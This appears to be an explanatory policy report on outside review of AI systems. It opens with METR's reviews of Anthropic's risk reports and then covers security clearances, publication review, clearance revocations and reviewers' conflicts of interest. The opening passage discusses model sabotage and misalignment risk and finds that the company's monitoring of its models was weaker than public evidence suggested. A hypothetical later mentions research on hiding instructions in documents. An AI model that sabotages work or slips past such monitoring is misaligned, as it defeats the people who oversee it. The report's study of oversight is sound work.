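The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but they disagreed with its reasons. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version convinced them that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

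The secret examples therefore changed the explanation but not the overall verdict. The explanation matters because good monitoring might keep working as models improve, while safety that depends on limited ability disappears when the next model is better. Someone who had read only the public report could have reached the right conclusion about July's models and then trusted it for too long.

METR saw much more for its next review, including extensive internal company data. This review examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The public report said that it was doing so significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The reviewers again agreed that catastrophic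 risk was low, but thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic said the information could help rival developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

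Withheld material doesn't always matter this much. For the earlier sabotage review, METR read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public report and still agreed with the company. Weeks of public use without a major incident had added to METR's confidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. But the public can't tell whether withheld material matters, because someone has to read it to find out. METR needed only the companies' consent to do that, but for a military system the government would also have to agree.

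### What stays out of reach

The error rate on real targets is the most important thing that outsiders can't learn from public evidence. Suppose a model correctly classifies 95 per cent of military vehicles and 95 per cent of civilian ones in a public test. If the armed forces use it on 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military, it will correctly flag 95 of those and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 civilian vehicles, so about five in six alerts will be false. If half the vehicles are military, only one alert in twenty will be false. Outsiders know the test results but not the mix of vehicles, which depends on where commanders use the system. Even the armed forces may not know their true error rate unless someone checks afterwards what each target was.

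Changes made for the military version could raise or lower the 95 per cent figure. Extra training on drone footage might make the model better at recognising vehicles, while looser filters might make it give an answer when it should report uncertainty. An expert could train a public model on similar footage to get a rough idea of what is possible, but without the military's data and settings, this would test a different model.

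Outsiders also have difficulty learning how operators use the output. Researchers can ask volunteers to check a model's suggestions under time pressure and count how many mistakes they catch. But volunteers don't have a commander waiting for an answer, or months of experience with a system that has usually been right. To find out how much checking operators do, an expert would need logs of how long analysts spent on each suggestion and how often they rejected one.

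Those numbers would mean little without knowing the rules the operators follow. Published law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, but the instructions for a particular operation may also specify how certain an analyst must be, who has to approve a strike and how much harm to civilians a commander may accept. A model that is wrong one time in ten could be useful for deciding which footage an analyst watches first, but it would be far too unreliable as the basis for a strike that nobody checks. An outsider who can't see the instructions may not know which of these tasks the model is being used for.

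## What does a security clearance cost an academic or engineer?

An outside expert will usually need a security clearance to see the error rates and operators' instructions that armed forces keep secret. In the United States, a top secret clearance now takes about eight months to get. The duties that come with it matter more than the wait, because they affect what the expert may publish, whom they can work with and where they can travel, and some last for life. The government can also take the clearance away, which should worry anyone whose job is to find fault with a government project.

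### Getting cleared in the United States

If the Pentagon wants a computer scientist to estimate how often a model misreads intelligence reports, the scientist's sponsor has to confirm that the task requires access to secrets. The sponsor then either takes the scientist on as an adviser or arranges the work through a contractor.

The scientist fills in Standard Form 86, a questionnaire of more than 100 pages about past homes and jobs, foreign relatives and contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. The government is introducing a simpler form, but it collected only about 300 copies between April and June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, which oversees vetting across the US government, admits that the vetting has led many qualified people to give up on government work.

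Investigators then check the answers. They look at credit and criminal records, confirm jobs and degrees, and interview the applicant and the applicant's friends, neighbours and co-workers. Officials called adjudicators weigh the results against 13 published guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, money problems and drinking.

ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reported the average times for contractors' staff in 2026. A first top secret clearance took 243 days: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. A secret clearance took 197 days. If the scientist's sponsor began the paperwork on 4 January 2027, an average top secret case would finish on 4 September. By then the armed forces might have replaced the model, as they did when they replaced Claude in Maven.

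These figures look worse than earlier ones partly because the government has changed how it counts. It used to report only the fastest 90 per cent of cases. On that basis, *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (ClearanceJobs, 2026) reports that a top secret clearance took 227 days in the last quarter of 2025. The official statistics have also been unreliable. The recruitment blog post *DCSA Processing Times* reports that the GAO found errors in 36 of the 42 timing figures it sampled. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs most of the checks, now uses AI for small decisions that a person then reviews. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's claims of a dramatic speed-up, which the average times do not yet show.

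The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates from incomplete data that roughly 80 per cent of new workers can start before the final decision. But permission to start work after a few quick checks does not entitle anyone to read top secret files, so it is of limited use to a reviewer.

Some intelligence agencies also require a polygraph, and their whole process takes 9 to 12 months on average, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*. The examiner may ask about crime, drugs, espionage and lies on the security forms. In 2003 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate for agencies to rely on in screening employees. The Pentagon is now overhauling its polygraph interviews. It had been preparing AI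 tools to judge trustworthiness from text, voices and faces, but officials now say that some of that AI is not part of the overhaul, as Sternstein (2026) reported in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of loyalty?*

If the decision is favourable, the scientist signs a non-disclosure agreement and can start work once an official confirms the need to know. Continuous vetting, which has replaced reinvestigations every few years, then lasts as long as the clearance. Automated searches of official records alert the agency to events such as an arrest or a large debt. The Performance Accountability Council reports that the backlog of alerts needing further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026. Most people can keep working while an alert is open, but ClearanceJobs found that an open alert can stop them from joining a special access programme, and that nobody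 can tell them how long the delay will last.

### Getting cleared in the United Kingdom

The closest British equivalent of a top secret clearance is Developed Vetting. Anyone who needs frequent, unsupervised access to top secret material must have it, and the government reviews it at least every seven years. *National security vetting* lists the checks, which do not include a polygraph. Investigators examine the applicant's finances in detail, speak to referees and conduct an interview that usually lasts about three hours. The interview covers family, drugs, money, foreign travel and "general political views", according to the government's guidance for applicants, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*. The officers are supposed to look for vulnerability to pressure and make no moral judgements, but an academic who has campaigned against autonomous weapons may still be uncomfortable answering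 the question about politics.

A British clearance belongs to its sponsor, so an expert whose assignment ends can't keep it for the next government project.

The British vetting agency aims to finish 85 per cent of Developed Vetting cases within 95 days, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Developed Vetting (DV) Clearance Applications* (2024). It fell far short of this target in 2022. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) found that only 7 per cent of cases met the 95-day limit in April and 54 per cent in November. When the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis was asked for the current share in November 2025, he replied in *Government Departments* (2025) only that the agency was meeting its targets. Jarvis (2026) added in *Defence* that detailed figures could prejudice national security. Outside experts in Britain can therefore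 plan around the target, but they have no published average processing time.

### Who cannot apply

American clearances are for citizens. Agencies can occasionally give a foreigner limited access to particular secrets, but a foreign academic has little chance of getting it. Peter Schiffer and Frederick Chang served on a National Academies study of how intelligence agencies could work with researchers. Their 2023 article in Issues in Science and Technology, *Academia's Openness Could Strengthen its Partnerships With the Intelligence Community*, says that foreign nationals at universities are "almost always ineligible". Many can't even work with unclassified technology under export controls.

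The citizenship rule excludes a large part of the AI field. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, studied researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top-tier researchers working in the United States, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China, 37 per cent in the United States and the rest elsewhere. A first degree is only a rough guide to citizenship, since some Americans study abroad and many immigrants later become citizens, so the share who can't get a clearance must be well below 63 per cent. Nobody seems to have a precise figure, but it could easily be a third or more.

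Citizens with close foreign ties can apply, though their cases may take longer. Adjudicators consider whether a foreign government could pressure the applicant through relatives or property abroad. For example, a naturalised American with parents in Beijing may be the best person to assess a model's Chinese translations but also one of the hardest to clear.

The British rules depend more on where someone has lived. Departments usually expect about ten years' residence in the United Kingdom for Developed Vetting, though they can reserve some posts for British nationals. A foreign researcher who has spent a whole career in London may qualify for some work, but one who arrived three years ago for a doctorate probably will not.

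### Pre-publication review

Academics build their careers on publications. A classified report does little for a tenure case if nobody on the committee can read it. Access to secret material can also delay papers that contain nothing secret.

The standard American non-disclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, forbids the signer for life from revealing classified information, but does not require them to submit everything they write for review. People with access to intelligence compartments sign a second agreement, which requires them to submit any writing that might draw on the protected intelligence or describe related activities. Until they have written permission, they can't show the draft to anyone who lacks the same access, which rules out most co-authors, editors and peer reviewers. The Pentagon and the CIA also have their own rules, which cover military or intelligence subjects more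 broadly.

The author sends the draft to the agency's review office, which may pass it on to other agencies whose secrets it might contain. Reviewers can clear it, ask for changes or refuse permission. They are supposed to remove only classified information from former staff's drafts, but the government decides what is classified. The author can appeal within the agency and then go to court, which takes more time. The Federation of American Scientists describes the process as increasingly onerous and internally contradictory.

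The Supreme Court's main decision on this is *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government accepted, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. The court still ruled against Snepp, six to three, because he had broken his agreement and denied the CIA the chance to check the book. It ordered him to hand over his earnings from the book and to submit future writing for review. An expert who skips the review can therefore lose in court even if the work contains nothing classified.

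*Edgar v. Haines* (2021) tested whether the system had grown too broad since then. Five former officials, including Timothy Edgar, who taught at Brown University, sued the CIA, the Pentagon and two other agencies. They argued that the rules were vague about what to submit, set no firm deadlines and gave reviewers too much discretion. A federal appeals court in Virginia upheld the rules as a reasonable way to protect secrets the former officials had agreed to keep. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2022, which left the ruling in force.

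Richard Immerman, another of the five plaintiffs, is the closest to an academic reviewer. He is a historian at Temple University who worked for the director of national intelligence from 2007 to 2009. In January 2013 he submitted a history of the CIA that he had written from public sources. About six months later, officials asked for extensive deletions, including some facts from newspaper articles. Another plaintiff, the former CIA analyst Melvin Goodman, waited 11 months for a decision on a memoir.

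Delays can also be political. In April 2020 the official reviewing a memoir by John Bolton, a former national security adviser who had fallen out with President Trump, concluded that it no longer contained classified information. The White House then ordered a second review by someone else. Bolton published in June without final permission, and the government sued. It dropped the case a year later, under a new president.

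A delay of months is particularly harmful in AI research. Suppose a scientist with access to intelligence compartments finishes a paper on 5 January 2027 about hiding instructions in documents. The experiments use only public models, but the scientist has seen similar attacks on a classified network and so has to submit the draft for review. The conference deadline is 28 January. The first agency replies on 4 February, after 30 days, and says that a second agency must review it. In April the second agency asks for two deletions. The scientist aims for another conference in May, but by then a rival laboratory has published the same attack.

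Many reviews are much quicker than this, and a short technical paper is easier to check than a memoir. A tenured professor with several projects can put up with an occasional delay, but a doctoral student who needs three papers to finish a thesis may not be able to.

### Students, travel and university rules

Professors do much of their research with students, but most students have no clearance and many are foreign. A professor who spends two days a week in a secure facility can't discuss that work in a seminar or give part of it to their students. Outside the facility, they have to remember which ideas came from secret documents.

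American clearance holders also have to report their private foreign travel and, in most cases, get approval before they leave. A trip to an academic conference usually counts as private travel, since the government is not sending the clearance holder. In 2026, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, ICLR and ICML, were in Rio de Janeiro and Seoul. Approval for trips like these is often routine, but it adds paperwork, and approval for a last-minute trip to China would be harder to get.

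The rules on foreign contacts are narrower than many academics fear. Clearance holders must report continuing relationships with foreign nationals that involve affection, personal obligation or the exchange of personal information, as well as any contact with a suspected foreign intelligence service. They do not have to report every conversation at a conference. But a close collaborator abroad can easily become a friend, and a cautious professor may let the collaboration lapse rather than explain it to a security officer.

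Some universities also limit classified or restricted research. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology keeps classified research off its main campus and does it at Lincoln Laboratory, a separate site. The University of Minnesota generally requires open research but allows exceptions. In July 2025 it made these exceptions easier to get, the student newspaper Minnesota Daily reported in March 2026. A senior administrator can now approve low-risk projects, such as those that exclude people from certain foreign countries. A project that bans publication or excludes all non-Americans still has to go through a full committee.

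The Minnesota Daily found that the University of Minnesota had approved about five restricted projects a year since 2020, compared with no more than one a year in the 2010s. Not all restricted projects are classified, and some protect trade secrets. But the university's planners acknowledged that such projects could make it harder for graduate students to write their theses and put foreign students at a disadvantage. Richard McGehee, a mathematics professor who resigned as head of department in 1990 rather than approve a proposed centre with the US Army, told the paper that secret research "doesn't belong on the University campus."

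An outside expert can avoid most of these rules by working as a consultant in a government building. The university may still require the expert to declare the work, but does not have to host it or enrol students in it. Consulting probably suits a short review of a military AI system better than a campus project does, although students learn nothing from it.

### Criminal penalties

Legal risk begins with the questionnaire, because deliberately lying to American investigators can bring up to five years in prison. Taking classified documents home without permission carries the same maximum, so a researcher used to copying files to a laptop would need to change that habit. Under the Espionage Act, disclosing national defence information to someone not entitled to it can bring up to ten years for each offence, and American courts have not accepted a public-interest motive as a defence.

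In the United Kingdom, the *National Security Act 2023* repealed the Official Secrets Acts of 1911, 1920 and 1939. It also introduced new offences of spying and helping foreign powers, the most serious of which carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. "The Official Secrets Acts" now refers mainly to the *Official Secrets Act 1989*, which still covers leaks and applies to people whether or not they have "signed" it.

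An outside expert who works for the Ministry of Defence would normally count as a government contractor under the 1989 Act. Contractors commit an offence if they make a damaging disclosure about defence without permission. The Act's definition of defence includes developing, operating and researching military equipment, so it would cover most military AI. Prosecutors must show that the disclosure harmed, or was likely to harm, the armed forces or British interests. The maximum sentence for a leak is two years. Contractors can also commit an offence by failing to take reasonable care of a document.

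The rules are stricter for experts who work closely with the intelligence services. A minister can serve them with a notice that makes them "notified persons", who can include outsiders such as lawyers, according to the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2019). Any unauthorised disclosure about intelligence is then an offence, even if it does no damage. Each notice lasts up to five years and can be renewed. After it ends, the expert must still keep quiet about what they learned while it was in force.

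The House of Lords has also ruled that the 1989 Act's sections on intelligence and intercepted communications allow whistleblowers no public-interest defence. The case concerned David Shayler, a former officer of the security service MI5 (LCCSA's *R v David Michael Shayler* (2002) summarises the ruling). A contractor who finds a dangerous fault in a targeting system can report it to the officials responsible, but the Act gives the contractor no general right to tell an MP or a journalist if those officials do nothing.

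### Losing the clearance

Governments have withdrawn clearances from people whose advice they disliked. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, chaired the scientific committee that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission. In 1949 the committee opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953. After a hearing the following spring, a review board found him loyal but called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing, and voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission upheld that decision by four votes to one on 29 June 1954.

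Oppenheimer had past communist associations, and he had lied to security officers about an approach on behalf of Soviet intelligence. The commission's majority based its decision on these matters and on his character, and denied that it was punishing him for his opinions. But officials had known most of the facts for years. His consulting contract was due to expire the day after the vote, so the commission could have let it lapse. In December 2022 the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, cancelled the decision, citing a flawed process.

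The Supreme Court limited later challenges in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance over criminal convictions and past drinking problems. By five votes to three, the court held that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could check whether the Navy had followed the proper steps but could not review its judgement. The court said that nobody has a right to a clearance and that predicting who might leak is a job for the executive.

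Until 2025, most decisions about clearances were made through an individual process that gave the person a chance to respond. That year President Trump began withdrawing clearances by presidential order. In January he revoked those of about 50 former officials, most of whom had signed a 2020 letter suggesting that reports about Hunter Biden's laptop resembled a Russian operation. He then issued orders against law firms. Four of them, Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey, sued. Four federal judges in Washington ruled for the firms in May and June, and the government appealed.

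An order of 9 April 2025 revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency who had contradicted Trump's claims about the 2020 election, and suspended the clearances of other people at SentinelOne, the security company where he worked. The company said fewer than ten employees had clearances, but Krebs resigned within days. A second order that day targeted Miles Taylor, a former homeland security official and critic of Trump, and suspended clearances at organisations associated with him, including the University of Pennsylvania. An academic thinking of criticising the government now has to consider the risk to colleagues' access too.

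In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, revoked the clearances of 37 more current and former officials, accusing them of abusing the public trust. One was Vinh Nguyen, a senior data scientist at the National Security Agency who worked on AI. The government did not publish evidence against each person.

Mark Zaid's case shows how far a court may go in response. Zaid is a lawyer who represents whistleblowers and intelligence officers, and in 2019 he helped represent the official whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke Zaid's access, along with that of political opponents such as Kamala Harris and Liz Cheney. Without access, Zaid could not see the secret evidence in some clients' cases. On 23 December 2025 Judge Amir Ali blocked the revocation while the case continued, finding that it was probably retaliation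 for Zaid's legal work. Ali concluded that *Egan* did not prevent him from doing so, because nobody had individually assessed whether Zaid was a security risk.

The ruling is encouraging for critics, but it left agencies free to withdraw Zaid's clearance for other reasons through their normal procedures. In November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington had refused to hear the constitutional claims of Jason Lee, an FBI employee who lost his clearance after polygraph tests, because judging them would have meant reviewing the FBI's security decision. Retaliation may therefore be easiest to challenge when a president announces it. An agency would be much harder to sue if it recorded a plausible security reason or decided that a troublesome expert no longer had a need to know.

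The threat of losing a clearance is more serious for some experts than for others. A tenured professor who loses access keeps the university job and can return to public research, but a security practitioner whose employer depends on classified contracts can lose their career. This may lead practitioners to soften a report even when nobody has threatened them, and outsiders cannot see what they left out.

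### Ellsberg's warning

Access to secrets can also change how people think, according to Daniel Ellsberg, the military analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers in 1971. In his memoir *Secrets* (2002), Ellsberg recalls what he told Henry Kissinger in late 1968, shortly before Kissinger became national security adviser. Ellsberg said Kissinger would first feel exhilarated by the new information, then foolish for having written about these subjects without it. Within weeks he would start to see people without clearances as fools. When one of them offered advice, he would wonder only what that person would say if they knew what he knew. Eventually he would become "incapable of learning from most people in the world", however much they knew about their own subjects.

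Ellsberg's description is worth taking seriously because he had held such clearances himself, but it is one man's recollection of a conversation more than 30 years earlier. Part of it has some experimental support. In *The Secrecy Heuristic*, Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd (2014) gave volunteers information about foreign-policy decisions and varied whether they described it as secret or public. The volunteers gave more weight to information described as secret and thought it was of higher quality. This is the bias Ellsberg described, but the volunteers were members of the public, so the experiments can't show what years of access do to an expert.

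A real example comes from the weeks before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Nine days later the US vice-president, Dick Cheney, said on television that ElBaradei was wrong, although the inspectors turned out to be right. Cheney may have dismissed their findings partly because he trusted American intelligence, though he also had political reasons to reject them.

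There is evidence against the warning too. The physicists who assessed boost-phase missile defence in 2003 included people from a nuclear weapons laboratory, and they still wrote a critical study from open literature. Ellsberg continued to learn from people without clearances, and turned against the Vietnam War partly after meeting young men who were going to prison for resisting the draft. The effect is probably strongest in senior officials who spend all day among secrets and have little time to read anything else. A professor who visits a secure facility for a few weeks and then goes back to teaching is less likely to stop listening to colleagues, but could still overrate a secret test just because it was secret.

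### What the expert gains

The main benefit of a clearance is access to evidence that outsiders can't reconstruct, such as the share of alerts that are false. If the computer scientist found a fault, the armed forces could fix it before it harmed anyone. A critic with only public evidence may be right about the same fault but unable to prove it to the people running the system.

Classified work can also help academics with their own research. Schiffer and Chang argue that intelligence problems offer academics unusual practical challenges and new approaches to basic research, although both writers would prefer universities to keep as much of the work as possible unclassified. A professor who has seen how analysts use a model may later design better public experiments, as long as the design reveals nothing secret. Later assignments should also be easier to start. According to the Performance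 Accountability Council, the Pentagon takes two days or less on average to accept someone who already holds a suitable clearance in another part of the department.

A clearance is therefore the smallest burden for a tenured citizen with few foreign collaborators and no urgent need to publish. It is a much larger burden for a young researcher whose students and co-authors come from several countries, and that researcher may well know more about the latest models. A government that waits for volunteers will tend to get the first kind of expert.

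## What conflicts of interest can remain when an expert has no company job?

A tenured professor with a new clearance may have no company job and still own a few shares in a supplier, use its computers for free, or need the Pentagon to renew a grant. Few people who know AI well are free of any financial stake in the companies under review, though some have smaller stakes than others. American ethics law is fairly strict about shares, but it hardly touches research funding and can do nothing about an expert's hope of being invited back.

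### Shares and consulting fees

If a reviewer who owns shares in the supplier reports a serious fault, the supplier may lose its contract and the shares may lose value. How serious this conflict is depends on the size of the company as well as the size of the stake. A $100 million contract would barely move Microsoft's share price, but it could make a start-up's early shareholders rich, including any academic who took shares as payment for advice.

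Some well-known advisers have held large stakes. Jane Harman, who chaired a commission reviewing US defence strategy for Congress, had 50,352 shares in the satellite company Iridium in March 2022. They were worth about $3 million when Responsible Statecraft (2023) wrote about the commission. Iridium also paid Harman $180,000 in 2021 for sitting on its board. Six of the eight commissioners had financial ties to contractors. A spokesperson for the Senate Armed Services Committee replied that they had all committed to following the government's ethics policies.

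A consultant who owns no shares in a company may still soften a finding about it, because the company can stop hiring them. Shares or consulting work can also make an expert too harsh on a company's competitors. The companies on the Pentagon's classified networks compete with one another, so a reviewer with a stake in Google has a reason to find fault with OpenAI.

### Grants and free computing

Company research grants usually go to the university, but they pay for the professor's students and equipment. Professors can also depend on computing credits, which let researchers use a company's cloud computers for free. Experiments on large models are expensive, and a laboratory that has built its work around one company's machines can't easily switch. A professor could protect this support without falsifying anything, by choosing a milder question or giving the company the benefit of the doubt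 when the evidence is ambiguous.

Company funding is common among AI academics. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla found in 2021 that more than half of the tenure-track AI academics whose funding was known at four prominent North American universities had received money from large technology companies. The figure predates ChatGPT, and it doesn't show how much each person received or whether the money changed anyone's conclusions. The best evidence that funding can change conclusions comes from medicine. A 2017 Cochrane review found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices reached favourable conclusions more often than other studies.

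An expert with no company job may still have a defence grant, which ties them to the military as the buyer. A count of AI academics with military funding is hard to find, but *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) reports that Carnegie Mellon, a leading AI university, gets 42 per cent of its research funding from the Pentagon. Only two universities receive more Pentagon money, and most probably depend on it much less.

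Widder and colleagues also searched 7,187 documents in which the Pentagon invited research proposals between 2007 and 2023. Even when the Pentagon advertised money for "basic" research, supposedly with no application in mind, it favoured proposals that met military needs. One fellowship for "blue sky" research also aimed to build long-term relationships between academics and the Pentagon. In its invitations, the Pentagon repeatedly praised progress on some military technology and then named a remaining problem that needed more research money.

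An academic who has spent years answering such invitations might treat a dangerous fault in a targeting system as the next research problem, when it is a reason to stop using the system. The study can't show that this happens, because it examined what the Pentagon asked for, not how Pentagon-funded academics later judged the Pentagon's systems. One of its authors, Lucy Suchman, had also co-written the 2018 letter against Project Maven. But the concern extends beyond critics of military AI and beyond the United States. Members of the House of Lords have asked about academics on a British defence panel.

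### Future work and continued access

Reviewers may also be thinking about their next job. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in Science in 2023 that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. A young reviewer may well apply to the company under review within a few years, and a senior one will write references for students who apply there. A security practitioner who hopes for the next testing contract has a similar conflict of interest.

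The sponsor has more direct influence because it controls the expert's access. NOTUS's *Hegseth Stocks Defense Policy Board With Trump Allies Following Purge* (2026) reports that in April 2025 Hegseth removed every member of the Defense Policy Board, a panel of outside advisers on strategy, saying the Pentagon needed "fresh thinking". Even JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who have advised the US government on secret projects since 1960, depends on a sponsor to renew its contract.

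Reviewers who depend on an organisation for access can still criticise it. METR criticised Anthropic's risk report and still saw much more for its next review. But Anthropic wanted outsiders to believe its report. The Pentagon is under less pressure to convince outsiders, and it can keep a critical review secret.

### The American rules for part-time advisers

When the Pentagon appoints an outside expert directly, it normally makes them a special government employee, a part-time or temporary adviser who can keep an outside job. These advisers may work for the government up to 130 days in any one-year period. Their terms on Pentagon boards can last up to four years, but the department decides each year whether to renew them.

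The main conflict-of-interest rule for advisers is a criminal law, 18 U.S.C. 208, which also applies to full-time officials. It forbids both groups to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that affects their own financial interests. The interests of a spouse, a minor child and an outside employer count too, as do those of any organisation with which the adviser is negotiating for a job. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022) put the penalties at up to five years in prison, or a civil fine of up to $110,107 for each violation.

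A contract counts as a particular matter, and so would an assessment of one company's product. A recommendation that the government should spend more on AI usually does not, because it affects too many people and organisations. An adviser can also work on a contract while owning up to $15,000 of publicly traded shares in the companies involved, and holdings of any size in most diversified investment funds are exempt.

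Officials can waive the rule. For most advisers, the official must decide that the interest is too small to affect the integrity of the adviser's work. Members of advisory committees face a looser test and can get a waiver if the government's need for them outweighs the potential conflict. That test favours people with rare knowledge, who often have the closest company ties. The public can request copies of waivers.

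However, the public usually can't see what the advisers own, because special government employees generally file a confidential financial disclosure that only ethics officials read. Sludge (2025) raised this problem when Elon Musk was a special government employee and his company SpaceX was a growing Pentagon contractor. Public disclosures allow outsiders to start an inquiry. POGO learned from the public disclosure of Thomas Williams, a White House budget official overseeing defence programmes, that he had between $2 million and $10 million of Palantir stock through his wife. After POGO published the story, the budget office's ethics staff gave it a record of a large sale that the disclosure had left out.

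Record-keeping is also weak. Senator Charles Grassley (2024) cited a 2016 GAO report on special government employees who did not sit on boards. Most of the agencies surveyed had trouble producing reliable data on these employees, and some misunderstood the category. Grassley also complained that the Pentagon had not fully answered any of his 2023 requests. 18 U.S.C. 208 does not normally apply to an expert who works through a contractor, so any protection has to come from the contract.

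### A professor with three ties

Suppose the Pentagon appoints a professor as a special government employee for 40 days to assess an AI model that runs in Amazon's cloud on a secret network. The professor has a $600,000 Pentagon grant for image recognition research, $50,000 of free credits from Amazon Web Services, and $8,000 of shares in a start-up that a former student founded. The start-up makes the software that shows analysts the model's answers.

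The professor must list the shares on the confidential form. They must also step aside from any work that could affect the start-up, unless they sell the shares or get a waiver. The exemption for small holdings does not apply because the start-up's shares are not publicly traded. If the professor had put the same $8,000 into Amazon shares, they could have assessed Amazon's part of the system without a waiver.

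The grant belongs to the university, so the professor would list the university as an employer but would not normally list the grant. The Pentagon knows about the grant, but the office in charge of the review may not. The professor must stay out of decisions about the university's funding. Assessing Amazon's system does not directly affect the grant, so the law does not require recusal.

The credits are the hardest to trace because they are neither the professor's income nor the professor's property. Academics with Pentagon grants have to disclose their outside funding, so the credits may be on file somewhere. But the Pentagon uses those disclosures to look for foreign influence, according to *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (Sternstein, 2026). An inspector general found that the Pentagon had two people overseeing 27,000 research awards,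 and they would have little reason to notice a link to Amazon. Under a broader ethics regulation, advisers should step aside, or ask permission to continue, if a reasonable person who knew the facts would doubt their impartiality. An ethics officer could apply that rule to the credits, but only after learning about them.

No rule covers the professor's hope of a larger grant next year or their wish to be asked back. They would have to recuse themselves if they were negotiating for a job with Amazon, but not if they only hoped for one. A professor who had campaigned against military AI could also take part, although that commitment might bias their judgment as well. Selling the shares would solve the legal problem but leave the two larger ties in place.

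### Investors on the Defense Policy Board

Hegseth named a new Defense Policy Board on 29 June 2026 (National Security Institute, *Thomas P. Feddo, NSI Fellow, Selected as Member*, 2026). The Department of War listed 15 members, with former US trade representative Robert Lighthizer as chair and former senator Norm Coleman as vice-chair. They advise the Pentagon's leaders on strategy and modernisation. They would not normally test a model or choose a supplier, but they can influence what kinds of weapons the armed forces want.

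Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, counted at least eight members with close ties to the defence industry or foreign governments. Responsible Statecraft's *Half of new Pentagon advisory board works for military industry* gives the details:

- Marc Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in military start-ups.
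- Theo Wold is a senior counselor at Palantir.
- Blake Masters invests in technology start-ups and advises them.
- Christopher Williams runs a consulting firm with clients among the largest defence contractors.
- Tom Feddo founded a national security consulting firm.
- Michael Pillsbury had just joined a consulting firm that focuses on defence and AI.
- Mike Garcia is a former congressman and Raytheon executive.
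- Norm Coleman lobbies for the government of Saudi Arabia.

The headline overstates the evidence, because Coleman's listed client is a foreign government and some of the others have looser links to the industry. The remaining seven members are Lighthizer, Michael Anton, Rachel Bovard, Kenneth Jones, Daniel McCarthy, Chas Richard and Francis Sempa. McCarthy, a magazine editor, said that the United States had "no reason" to join Israel's 12-day war with Iran in 2025, so the board includes people willing to question military action.

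Andreessen's position is the most relevant to AI. NOTUS reports that his firm has invested in OpenAI and SpaceX. Both companies have agreements to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. The firm has also backed the weapons maker Anduril and the drone companies Skydio and Shield AI. In June, *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon's board, and the old line blurs* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the appointment as legal and noted that Andreessen's financial disclosure is sealed. Outsiders therefore can't check which matters he would have to avoid. Advice to modernise faster would often be too general to require recusal, even though it could be worth a great deal to his firm.

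Raw Story's *'Here to raid the cupboards?'* (2026), summarising a Guardian investigation, also reports that Andreessen Horowitz has invested in at least three major defence contractors alongside 1789 Capital, a fund in which the president's son Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. Scott Amey of the watchdog POGO worried that some advisers might use their seats to learn things that would help their employers or clients win contracts. Anduril's federal funding rose from roughly $760 million to about $1.25 billion in comparable periods before and after Trump returned to office. The board can't have caused that increase, because Hegseth had not yet appointed it.

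The Pentagon and Andreessen Horowitz did not respond to requests for comment on the appointments. In an earlier notice renewing the board, the Department of Defense (2025) said that members serve without pay and must give advice "free from conflict of interest". The lack of a salary may matter very little to an adviser with billions of dollars invested in the industry.

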